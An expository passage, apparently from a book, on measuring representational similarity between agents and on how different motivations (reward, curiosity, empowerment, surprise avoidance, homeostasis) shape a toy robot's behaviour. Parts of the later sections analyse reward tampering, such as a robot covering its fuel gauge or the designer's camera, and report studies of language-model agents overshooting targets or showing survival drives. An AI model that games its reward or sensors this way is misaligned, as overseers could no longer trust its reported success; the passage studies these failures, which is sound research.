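Rotating all of an agent's states together doesn't change these scores when they use ordinary distances. This is by design, because the choice of axes inside a network is arbitrary. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a proof that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change can't distinguish two agents if each uses at least as many numbers per item as there are items and no item's state is a linear combination of the others.

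For example, suppose a workshop contains a drum, a barrel, a plank, a brick, a tile and a bell. One agent has a camera, and its state is +1 for a round object and −1 for a rectangular one. The other has a microphone, and its state is the pitch an object makes when tapped. The pitch rises in equal steps from 1 for the drum to 6 for the bell, in the order listed.

| Object | Camera's two nearest | Microphone's two nearest | Shared |
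|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | barrel, bell | barrel, plank | 1 |
| Barrel | drum, bell | drum, plank | 1 |
| Plank | brick, tile | barrel, brick | 1 |
| Brick | plank, tile | plank, tile | 2 |
| Tile | plank, brick | brick, bell | 1 |
| Bell | drum, barrel | tile, brick | 0 |

The agents share 6 of 12 neighbours, an overlap of 0.5, but the rank correlation between their distances is only about 0.10 and their centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 0.09.

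### Calibration by shuffling

An overlap of 0.5 means little here, because the expected overlap would be 2/5 even if the two agents were unrelated. Each of the camera agent's neighbours would have a two in five chance of also being among the microphone agent's neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected overlap between unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$ in general.

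Shuffling the microphone's states among the objects, so that the drum might get the tile's pitch, and recomputing the overlap shows how much the score varies by chance. Because the camera sorts the objects into two groups of three, the 720 possible shuffles reduce to ten equally likely cases. These have 10, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 shared neighbours, an average of 4.8 out of 12, or 0.4. Three in ten shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing.

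Gröger and colleagues turn this into a calibrated score. They set a threshold $\tau$ that at most 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale what is left above it:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

In the workshop $\tau$ is 10/12, so the calibrated score is zero. Even the best overlap these two agents could reach, also 10/12, would score zero, because one shuffle in ten reaches it. Six items are too few to show any agreement between these two agents.

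Calibration matters more for CKA, because its chance level depends on the agents. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA after shuffling as $\sqrt{P_A P_B}/(n-1)$, where $P$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which an agent's states vary. Each agent in the workshop holds a single number, so $P$ is 1 and the chance level is 0.2. Their actual CKA is 0.09, which is below chance. A large network's states usually vary in many more directions, so it can score as more similar to every other network simply because it is large.

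Depth has a similar effect. Nobody knows which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare all of them and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, there are 900 comparisons, and the highest score can be high by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the items, the same way in every layer, and comparing the real best match with the best match from each shuffle.

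### Whether capable networks converge

These corrections matter because of a proposal that would make unfamiliar senses much less important. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. If this is right, the internal representations of an agent with unfamiliar senses should become more like those of other capable agents as it improves.

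Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could handle more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models. One of their explanations was that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for difference. They also noted that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so agents with different senses may be unable to converge completely.

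After calibration, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall layout disappears. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which items are near each other, not on how far apart they are.

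You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and also ignores distances. They tested a global pattern that also ignores distances, the *minimum spanning tree*, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. Agreement on these links remained after calibration too and generally grew with capability, but it weakened as they required the links' lengths to match. Their distinction is useful, but the tree captures little of the overall layout. Every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models.

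Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. Among 1,024 varied images, the ten most similar to a photograph of a car may include almost any wheeled vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to up to 15 million captioned images while still counting ten neighbours. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the set contains more cars, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. The overlap between models that used the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

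Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours lie closer together in a denser set, so part of the fall comes from a finer test. That is correct, but the finer test applies equally to two vision models, whose overlap fell much more slowly in Shi and colleagues' own measurements. A better objection would be that the captions leave out too much. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the captions, agreement rose but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that text and images give rise to overlapping *Umwelten*, in Uexküll's sense.

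These studies disagree partly because they test different things, and Shi and colleagues show how the tests are related. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of agents that passes the first also passes the second. Agents that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of those distances, and agents that agree on the order must agree on each item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, and agreement on neighbours and agreement on the tree do not imply each other. Mathematicians call this kind of branching order a lattice, and Shi and colleagues' *lattice representation hypothesis* is that what two agents share is the set of criteria they pass. The Platonic hypothesis is that agents agree on distances, at the top of the lattice, but the main evidence for it was neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

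The lattice does not settle whether capable networks converge on distances, and Shi and colleagues consider the question open. They found that calibrating the best match over all layers can destroy a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose a layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested, though two of those families had only three sizes each. In another family, BLOOMZ, leaving out a step that clips extreme values changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Because these trends depend so much on how the numbers are prepared, they are weak support for either side.

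Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if all capable networks converged, this would not show that they represent a single underlying reality. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A state that usually occurs when a dog is present may also occur when a horse is present in bad light, so correlation alone does not determine whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. Two agents could have the same similarity tables, make the same mistakes, and still represent different things. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents also depends on its function and on how the rest of the system uses it, which a similarity table leaves out.

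Their objection is a good one against the strong claim about reality, but it doesn't apply to a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks merely learn similar statistics. Even that similarity may arise simply because vision and language models often learn from overlapping parts of the internet. An agent that learned from radio signals on another planet would be a much better test.

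### Comparisons with people

Researchers can't read out a person's internal states as they can a network's, so comparisons with people often use ratings. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took existing ratings of about 4,400 words by thousands of people and asked four language models to rate the same words on the same scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much one experiences what the word refers to through a given sense, and five measured how much one experiences it by moving a given part of the body. Xu and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's on each scale. They also ran RSA on each group of scales, using a word's ratings in place of an internal state.

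They then tested whether a model resembled individual people less than people resembled each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 combinations of model and scale for the first group of scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the combinations for the senses and movement. The models in the previous section answered questions about touch, taste and smell better than people did, but knowing which fruit has the roughest skin is different from knowing how much of people's idea of a fruit comes from touching it.

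Two of the models Xu and colleagues studied had learned from images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from Google's text-only PaLM to its successor, Gemini. These results are consistent with images helping, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues had limited information about how OpenAI and Google trained their models, so they could not isolate the effect of the images.

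More recent language models still differ from people in the associations they produce for abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as *justice*. They sorted the answers into sensory or bodily experience, emotions and internal states, social matters, and purely verbal associations, then correlated how often each category appeared for each word in the models' answers and in people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with other words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions.

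The people in the first experiment had responded to German nouns and the models to English translations, which may explain part of that gap. Translation would not explain why models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger or more capable models were also not reliably more similar to people.

The result was different when Chlapanis and colleagues directly asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The models can evidently judge how a word relates to emotion, but unless asked about it, they don't draw on emotion as people do. A study that used only ratings would therefore have made them look much more human.

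Instructions also affect a model's internal states. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked language models trained only on text to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described, then averaged the models' internal states as they wrote. When told to "see", a model represented more of the same items as similar as a vision model did, and when told to "hear", its overlap with a model trained on sounds increased. Rewriting the text without its sensory words undid much of this effect. Adding random visual words to captions reduced the overlap, so the descriptions had to fit the scene. The instruction had no such effect when the models only read the caption and wrote nothing.

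Asking a model to imagine seeing a captioned picture raised its accuracy on 2,334 questions only slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%. The overlap scores also come from sets of about a thousand items, and Koepke and colleagues have criticized such sets for testing only coarse agreement. Still, the study shows that a similarity score describes an agent doing a particular task, so a low score may mean that the experimenter recorded the wrong state.

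### How the choice of items can mislead

The choice of test items can decide the result. In the warehouse example, one agent senses colour and another heat. If every red object in the test is hot and every blue one cold, the two agents have identical similarity tables, but if half the objects of each colour are hot, their CKA is zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that neural networks alone are unlikely to explain how similar their representations are, because the data researchers show them also matter.

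Most studies choose items from human categories, which can create agreement that comparison with a shuffled baseline does not remove. Suppose two agents are compared on ten dogs and ten cars, and agree only that dogs are unlike cars. If each item has two nearest neighbours, the agents will share 2/9 of them on average, because both choose from the nine other items of the same kind. Shuffling all twenty items gives a chance level of 2/19, about half as much. Testing for finer agreement requires shuffling dogs only with dogs and cars only with cars. Gröger and colleagues warn that their method needs such restricted shuffles when items come in groups.

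Human categories can also hide what is unusual about an agent. A set of Wikipedia photographs includes many things people care to photograph, but no items that differ from each other only in their radio signals. Testing an agent with a radio receiver would require adding items from its own surroundings, including some that people cannot tell apart by sight.

### Agreement on similarity and agreement on use

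An agent's similarity table doesn't show what the agent does with its states. Two boiler-room robots could have identical tables even if one is rewarded for hot pipes and the other for cold ones. Two agents can also behave identically but have different tables. Suppose one stores a room's temperature and humidity as $(t, h)$, while the other stores $(10t, h)$ and divides the first number by ten whenever it uses it, so that both make the same decisions. For the first agent, a room at $(0,0)$ is closer to one at $(1,0)$ than to one at $(0,3)$, because the distances are 1 and 3. For the second agent, the distances are 10 and 3, so the room at $(0,3)$ is closer.

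Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and then reproduce their inputs. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of networks passed the tests of agreement on neighbours, distances or centered kernel alignment (CKA), however many examples the networks learned from. Adding a standard penalty on large weights, which gave the networks no new information about the world, made them agree reliably once they had enough examples.

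A more direct test is to move part of one agent's state into another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the change to a network's internal state that would do most to make it produce each word. Using 1,446 words, excluding the test words, they fitted a single rotation between a text-only language model and a model that also takes images. They then rotated the text-only model's change from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the other model's states for a photograph of a dog. The second model answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

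The method also worked in both directions between language models and image classifiers that had never learned from text. This is the best evidence so far that networks with different inputs can use their internal states in similar ways, as well as treat the same items as alike. But people chose the classifiers' thousand categories, and every test used concepts that have English names. The result may not extend to an agent whose most important distinctions have no names.

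*Model stitching* compares networks without using words. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection, and tests whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous test of whether two networks' states are interchangeable. The models that matter most for comparing agents are those that predict the results of actions, and the paper says that research on convergence has hardly studied them.

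### What a score says about general intelligence

A high similarity score suggests that what is known about the first agent may help in understanding the second, at least for the kinds of item in the test. It is not evidence of general intelligence, since two copies of a thermostat would score 1 on every measure.

Huh and colleagues found that language models with more vision-like representations were better at common-sense and mathematical questions. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models, including many newer ones. The newer models did not follow the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average every time would have. Similarity to a vision model is therefore a poor substitute for testing what a language model can do.

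A low score is not evidence against general intelligence either. Chlapanis and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can do a very wide range of tasks, and found that more capable models were not reliably more similar to people.

A low score may mean that one agent lacks information that the other has, which would limit the goals it can achieve. It may also mean that both have the information but organise it differently, as in the workshop. The microphone gives a different pitch for each of the six objects, so by Blackwell's theorem it is at least as good as the camera for every goal that concerns them. An agent with the microphone can pick out the round objects by choosing pitches 1, 2 and 6. That rule would probably fail on a seventh object, and giving the agent new objects to sort would test this.

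## What different kinds of motivation make an agent do

Different kinds of motivation are easy to compare in a small building with four rooms that connect only to a central hub. The first room has a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random at every step. The second has a closed box that contains one of two equally likely facts, and the fact never changes. The third is a dark room where nothing ever happens, and the fourth is a dining room where each meal supplies three units of energy.

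A robot starts at the hub, three units short of energy. It knows everything about the building except which fact is in the box, and it can wait anywhere indefinitely. Its energy changes only when it eats. Readings outside the dark room contain slight noise, which matters only as a tie-breaker.

| Motivation | What counts as better | First choice | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward, one point per meal | More points | Meal | Eating forever |
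| Prediction error | Readings it failed to predict | Screen | At the screen |
| Information gain | Learning lasting facts | Box | Anywhere |
| Empowerment | More outcomes it could bring about | Hub | At the hub |
| Avoiding surprise | Predictable readings | Dark room | In the dark room |
| Expected free energy, with a preference for being fed | Preferred readings and information | Meal | Opens the box, then anywhere |
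| Homeostasis | Energy closer to the right level | Meal | Anywhere, without a second meal |

### External reward

An external reward can make any of the five places attractive, because the designer decides what earns it. Turing's pleasure line worked this way. If each meal earns one point and the discount is 0.9 per step, a robot that eats at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points, which is more than any other plan earns. Its first meal removes the deficit, and the next two leave it 3 and then 6 units over. The robot overeats because the designer, who wanted it well fed, forgot to specify when it should stop.

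A more careful designer could reduce the reward for later meals, but a suitable reward may not exist for every goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

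The ranking has to cover every pair, though it can treat two histories as equally good. It can't go round in a circle. If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C has to be better than a coin toss between B and C. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C has to be exactly as good as B. The last condition is about time. Adding the same step $t$ to the front of two histories has to multiply the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, that does not depend on the histories. The value of a history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

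$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Goals with a strict limit can fail the coin-toss condition. Suppose the robot should see as many pictures as possible while keeping its chance of going hungry at or below one half. Being fed and seeing one picture is then better than going hungry and seeing ten, because certain hunger breaks the limit. The order reverses when each option is mixed half and half with being fed and seeing no pictures, so no reward of this kind can express the goal. The lottery that includes ten pictures now has a chance of hunger of exactly one half, which is within the limit, and its average of 5 pictures beats the other lottery's 0.5.

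A dislike of risk can break the condition about time. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the number it didn't receive. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce this behaviour unless that step includes a record of the earlier result. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, in some environments, no reward of this kind can express some tasks. One example is the task of taking different actions in two states, regardless of which action goes with which state.

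If the reward can depend on the whole history, the condition about time is unnecessary, though such a reward may be impossible to compute in practice. The other four conditions still apply, so, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a reward cannot express a goal that involves values that cannot be compared.

### Curiosity as prediction error

An agent can also compute a reward from its own predictions. The simplest form of curiosity rewards each reading according to how improbable the agent thought it was:

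$$r_t = -\log_2 p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The robot gets 3 bits from the screen at every step, since each picture has a probability of 1/8. It gets 1 bit from the box when it opens it and nothing after that, so it goes to the screen and never leaves.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned much more slowly, though with enough time they sometimes learned to reach the maze's goal consistently. In the same study, when curiosity drove both players in a game of Pong, they learned to keep up long rallies.

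One fix is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The robot would then go to the box, because its error at the screen never falls. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and this fix to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared two versions of curiosity from Schmidhuber's 1991 papers on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells had a predictable pattern of 200 on-or-off pixels, and the rest showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the predictable cells was 7.1 with one version and 2.9 with the other. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the first agent had learned essentially nothing about the predictable cells.

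Other fixes also have weaknesses. An agent that seeks novelty would lose interest in eight pictures, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that an endless series of new pictures could trap it forever. An agent that ignores whatever it can't affect wouldn't be trapped by an ordinary television, but it could be if it had a remote control to change the picture.

What counts as noise also depends on the agent's senses. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that partial observation or a poor predictor can cause the same trouble as real randomness. Suppose a radio signal determined which picture appeared next on a screen. A robot with a receiver could learn to predict the pictures and would then lose interest, while a robot with only a camera would keep watching. A curious agent with unfamiliar senses might spend time on things people find dull, or ignore things people find fascinating.

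### Knowledge-seeking as information gain

In 2013, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described an agent that values a reading only for what it reveals about the world. The agent has a set of hypotheses $\nu$ about its environment, each with a probability $w_\nu$. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the information it expects to gain as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi),$$

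where $\xi$ is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, and KL measures how far a hypothesis's predictions are from that average.

The robot has two hypotheses, one for each fact that might be in the box. Each gives its own fact a probability of 1, while their average gives it 1/2, so each is 1 bit away from the average and the expected gain from opening the box is 1 bit. Both hypotheses and their average give every picture on the screen a probability of 1/8, so the expected gain from watching it is zero. The robot therefore opens the box and ignores the screen. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise does distract an agent that seeks high-entropy readings instead.

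Once the robot has opened the box, it has nothing left to learn and no reason to prefer one place to another, even though it is still hungry. In the real world, it would take much longer to run out of things to learn, but it would value every bit of information equally. The combination of a safe would be worth no more to it than an equally long list of which way up some pebbles had landed. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) makes the related argument that researchers can evaluate such agents by how much of the world they visit or how well they adapt their behaviour, but neither measure specifies what an agent should learn.

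A designer can combine knowledge-seeking with reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an algorithm called BayesExp, in which the agent normally pursues reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could influence what it later observes. In its one-step form, it is

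$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the action and $O'$ is the next reading. The formula asks how much information an agent could send to its own sensors by choosing its actions. An agent that can reliably produce any of $N$ distinguishable readings has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$ bits.

If the robot can tell the places apart, it has 2 bits of control at the hub, because it can choose any of four rooms. In each room it has 0 bits, because the only door leads back to the hub. The screen's eight pictures add nothing because the robot can't control them. The robot therefore stays at the hub.

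These figures count only moves through a door. If waiting also counts as a move, the robot has 2.3 bits at the hub and 1 bit in each room. If it also looks two steps ahead, all five places score 2.3 bits, because it can get from any of them to any other in two steps. How far ahead an agent looks can therefore determine where it goes.

The best choice of $p(a)$ in the formula gives the four exits equal probability, but the robot at the hub doesn't use any of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that this choice of $p(a)$ is used to score a state, not to predict behaviour. When an empowerment-seeking agent fails, it is typically because it keeps its options open and never takes one.

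*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead measures how much an agent's actual choices affect later states, and proposes this as a sign of capability. A robot that always waited at the hub would score zero.

An agent's sensors determine which kinds of influence count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the sensor in its formula as the part that selects what the agent tries to control. If the robot could only tell light from dark, the four exits would give it 1 bit instead of 2.

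### Avoiding surprise

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means $-\log p(o)$, the improbability of a reading under the agent's model of the world. An agent usually can't calculate this exactly, so it minimizes a quantity called free energy:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big) - \log p(o),$$

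where $q(s)$ is the agent's approximate belief about the state of the world. The KL term is never negative, so surprise cannot be higher than the free energy.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses, as a three-way conversation, the objection that the least surprising thing to do is to find a dark room and stay there. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent's model expects. An animal that expects light, food and company would find a dark room very surprising, while some cave animals are well suited to one. If the robot's model gives darkness a probability of only 1/64, each step in the dark room produces 6 bits of surprise, twice as much as the screen.

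This reply works only if experience doesn't change that expectation. A robot that sat in the dark and updated its model in the ordinary way would soon expect darkness. The expectation therefore has to act as a preference, and the theory does not determine which preferences an agent should have. Thornton similarly complains in the conversation that if the model can be anything, the principle becomes true by definition. Friston and colleagues accept some of this, and Friston compares the principle to the tautology that what survives is fit. Someone designing an agent would therefore need to scrutinize its preferences as closely as a reward.

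Later versions of the theory have the agent minimize *expected free energy*, which looks ahead. One common form is

$$G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tilde p(o)\big] - I(s; o),$$

where $\tilde p$ gives high probability to preferred readings and $I(s;o)$ is the information the agent expects to gain about the world. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that the information term draws agents out of dark rooms, and that it follows from the mathematics instead of being an extra assumption. They were replying to Sun and Firestone, who had pointed out that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which do not seem useful even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a testable hypothesis itself.

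Suppose the robot's only preference is for feeling fed, with $\tilde p$ = 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry". Lower scores are better. The meal scores 0.15, the box scores 3.3 − 1 = 2.3, and the other places score 3.3, so the robot eats first. After that, it feels fed everywhere, and the box is the best choice because of the information in it.

But the result depends on what counts as information about the world. If the picture currently on the screen is part of the state $s$, each look provides 3 bits. The robot would still eat first, but then go to the screen and stay there. To avoid this, a designer has to count only information about lasting facts.

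### Homeostasis

*Homeostasis* means keeping quantities such as temperature or energy close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive a reward from it. They define a *drive* $D$ that grows as the agent's internal quantities $h_i$ move away from their set points $h_i^*$, and a reward equal to the reduction in that drive:

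$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

With $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, the robot's drive is the square of its energy deficit. The first meal reduces the drive from 9 to 0, which gives a reward of 9. A second meal would leave the robot 3 units over and raise the drive back to 9, which would give a reward of −9. The robot therefore eats once and stops. If it used one unit of energy per step, another meal would become worthwhile at a deficit of 2, when it would reduce the drive from 4 to 1.

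Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with $n > m > 1$, which allow one need to reduce the value of relieving another. For example, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, relieving a thirst of 1 is worth 1 to an agent that isn't hungry, but only 0.06 to an agent with a hunger of 3.

They also show that the agent has to discount later rewards. Without discounting, the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Eating now and eating after ten hungry steps would both earn 9, so the agent would have no reason to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the delayed meal is worth about 3.1.

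An agent that learns by trial and error might have to experience dangerous states before it learns to avoid them. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. It never went more than 40 units away in a million steps, because it learned that moving further away was bad before it had gone far. But if 35 units were fatal, the agent could still die before it learned this.

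Homeostasis can also change what agents with other motivations do. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews how intrinsic motivations can fail to keep an agent exploring, and proposes testing agents in a world with limited resources, where they can't repeat the same behaviour forever. If the curious robot needed energy to keep running, it would have to leave the screen to eat. But it would probably go straight back, since it would be eating only to see more pictures.

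### How senses limit what a motivation can refer to

An animal usually can't wait for digestion to find out whether a meal was worth eating. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates from taste and smell how much the meal will reduce its drive, and that this estimated reduction is its reward. They use this to explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key began to deliver water, into the mouth for some animals and directly into the stomach for others. Only the animals that got water by mouth learned to use the yellow key, although other experiments showed that water satisfies thirst equally well by either route.

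Artificial sweeteners cause the opposite error, because they taste of energy they don't supply. If a fake meal tasted like 3 units of energy, the robot would earn a reward of 9 every time it ate one. Its real deficit would stay at 3, so the meals would never satisfy it.

The same problem affects any reward that depends on observations, which is why the boiler-room robot could earn its reward by pressing its sensor against a cold wall. Suppose the hungry robot has a fuel gauge that is right nine times in ten, and the robot earns a point whenever the gauge reads "full". Eating earns it an average of 0.9 points per step, while sticking a picture of a full gauge over the real one earns it 1 point per step. A robot that is better at planning is more likely to find this option.

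One alternative is to define the agent's goal in terms of the state of the world it infers. The robot would then choose actions by the probability that its tank really is full. Suppose it now puts that probability at 0.1. Eating would raise it to nearly 1. Covering the gauge would leave it at 0.1, because the robot knows that the picture will show "full" whatever is in the tank, so it has no reason to cover the gauge.

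This depends on the robot having an accurate model of its own senses. If someone else covered the gauge without the robot's knowledge, the robot would treat each "full" reading as new evidence, and its estimate would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.99. Training can also bring the original problem back. If developers reward an agent for its own estimate of success, training will reinforce whatever raises that estimate, including mistakes.

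Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that depend on the agent's own observations from goals that depend on the designer's. Using the designer's observations helps if the designer can see things that the agent can't alter, such as the tank itself. But an agent that can reach the designer's camera can cover that camera too. A goal about the world also can't extend the agent's senses. If two states are equivalent for an agent in Ay and Löhr's sense, the agent could never collect evidence showing which one it had brought about.

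Intrinsic motivations differ in how easily an agent can satisfy them by tampering with its senses. A curious agent could connect its camera to a random-number generator, and an agent that avoids surprise could switch its camera off. A keypad that could put any of 16 readings directly on its own sensor would give an empowerment-seeking agent 4 bits of empowerment, more than the hub offers. An information-seeking agent has the least to gain, because it learns nothing about the world from a reading it chose itself, provided it knows where the reading came from.

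### Motives that do not aim at a reward

All of the agents so far choose whatever scores best on some quantity. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, argued that an agent's design can instead include mechanisms that create a goal whenever they detect a certain kind of situation, much as a reflex produces a movement. The agent then pursues the goal without expecting any reward for achieving it. Evolution could favour such a mechanism because the goals it produces tend to be useful, even if the animal doesn't know why.

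For example, the robot might have a rule that creates the goal of opening any closed box it sees. Like the information-seeking robot, it would go to a box as soon as it saw one, but it would also open a box whose contents it already knew.

A robot that earned a point each time it opened a box might at first behave much like the robot with the rule. Once a box was open, the robot with the rule would have no reason to close it, but the reward-seeking robot could earn more points by closing and reopening it, and would do so forever.

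Triggered motives avoid one kind of tampering because the agent does not try to produce more triggers. But anything that resembles the trigger will set them off, and the agent may not notice when the resulting goal is pointless. For example, someone could keep the robot busy indefinitely by giving it more closed boxes. Uexküll's tick has a similar weakness, because it drops when it smells butyric acid, whether or not the smell comes from a mammal.

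### Experiments with language models

Like Sloman's agents, language models in ordinary use receive no reward. The text they read prompts them to pursue one thing or another. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines what an already capable agent does when no reward, automatic check or curriculum indicates which activities are worthwhile. It found that the agent's activity could resemble play and produce knowledge that was useful later. This shows that a capable agent can stay active without a current reward, though earlier training may have encouraged this by rewarding similar activity.

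*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) likewise leaves the goal unstated. It puts language models in a simulated world where staying still uses 1 unit of energy per step, moving uses 2 and reproducing uses 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies, but it has no instruction to survive. If it looks for energy anyway, the motive has to come from its training or from how it interprets the situation.

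In other experiments, researchers tell the model what to aim for. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep one or two quantities at a target level while random changes disturbed them. At every step, the model read the current levels and a reward that was highest at the target, then chose how much to consume. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each task. Both models usually succeeded with one quantity, but with two they often began well and then consumed far too much of one.

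In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps and then let one rise until it was 227 units too high. In another, it kept increasing how much it consumed per step, from 15 units to 20, then 25, and eventually 325, and finished 10,978 units above the target. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, also reports that the models sometimes stopped correcting the other quantity when it drifted.

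The models also had trouble balancing two goods, each worth less the more of it they had. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided ten units per step between the goods, then put all ten into one. It ended with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two helped a lot, but some trials still failed.

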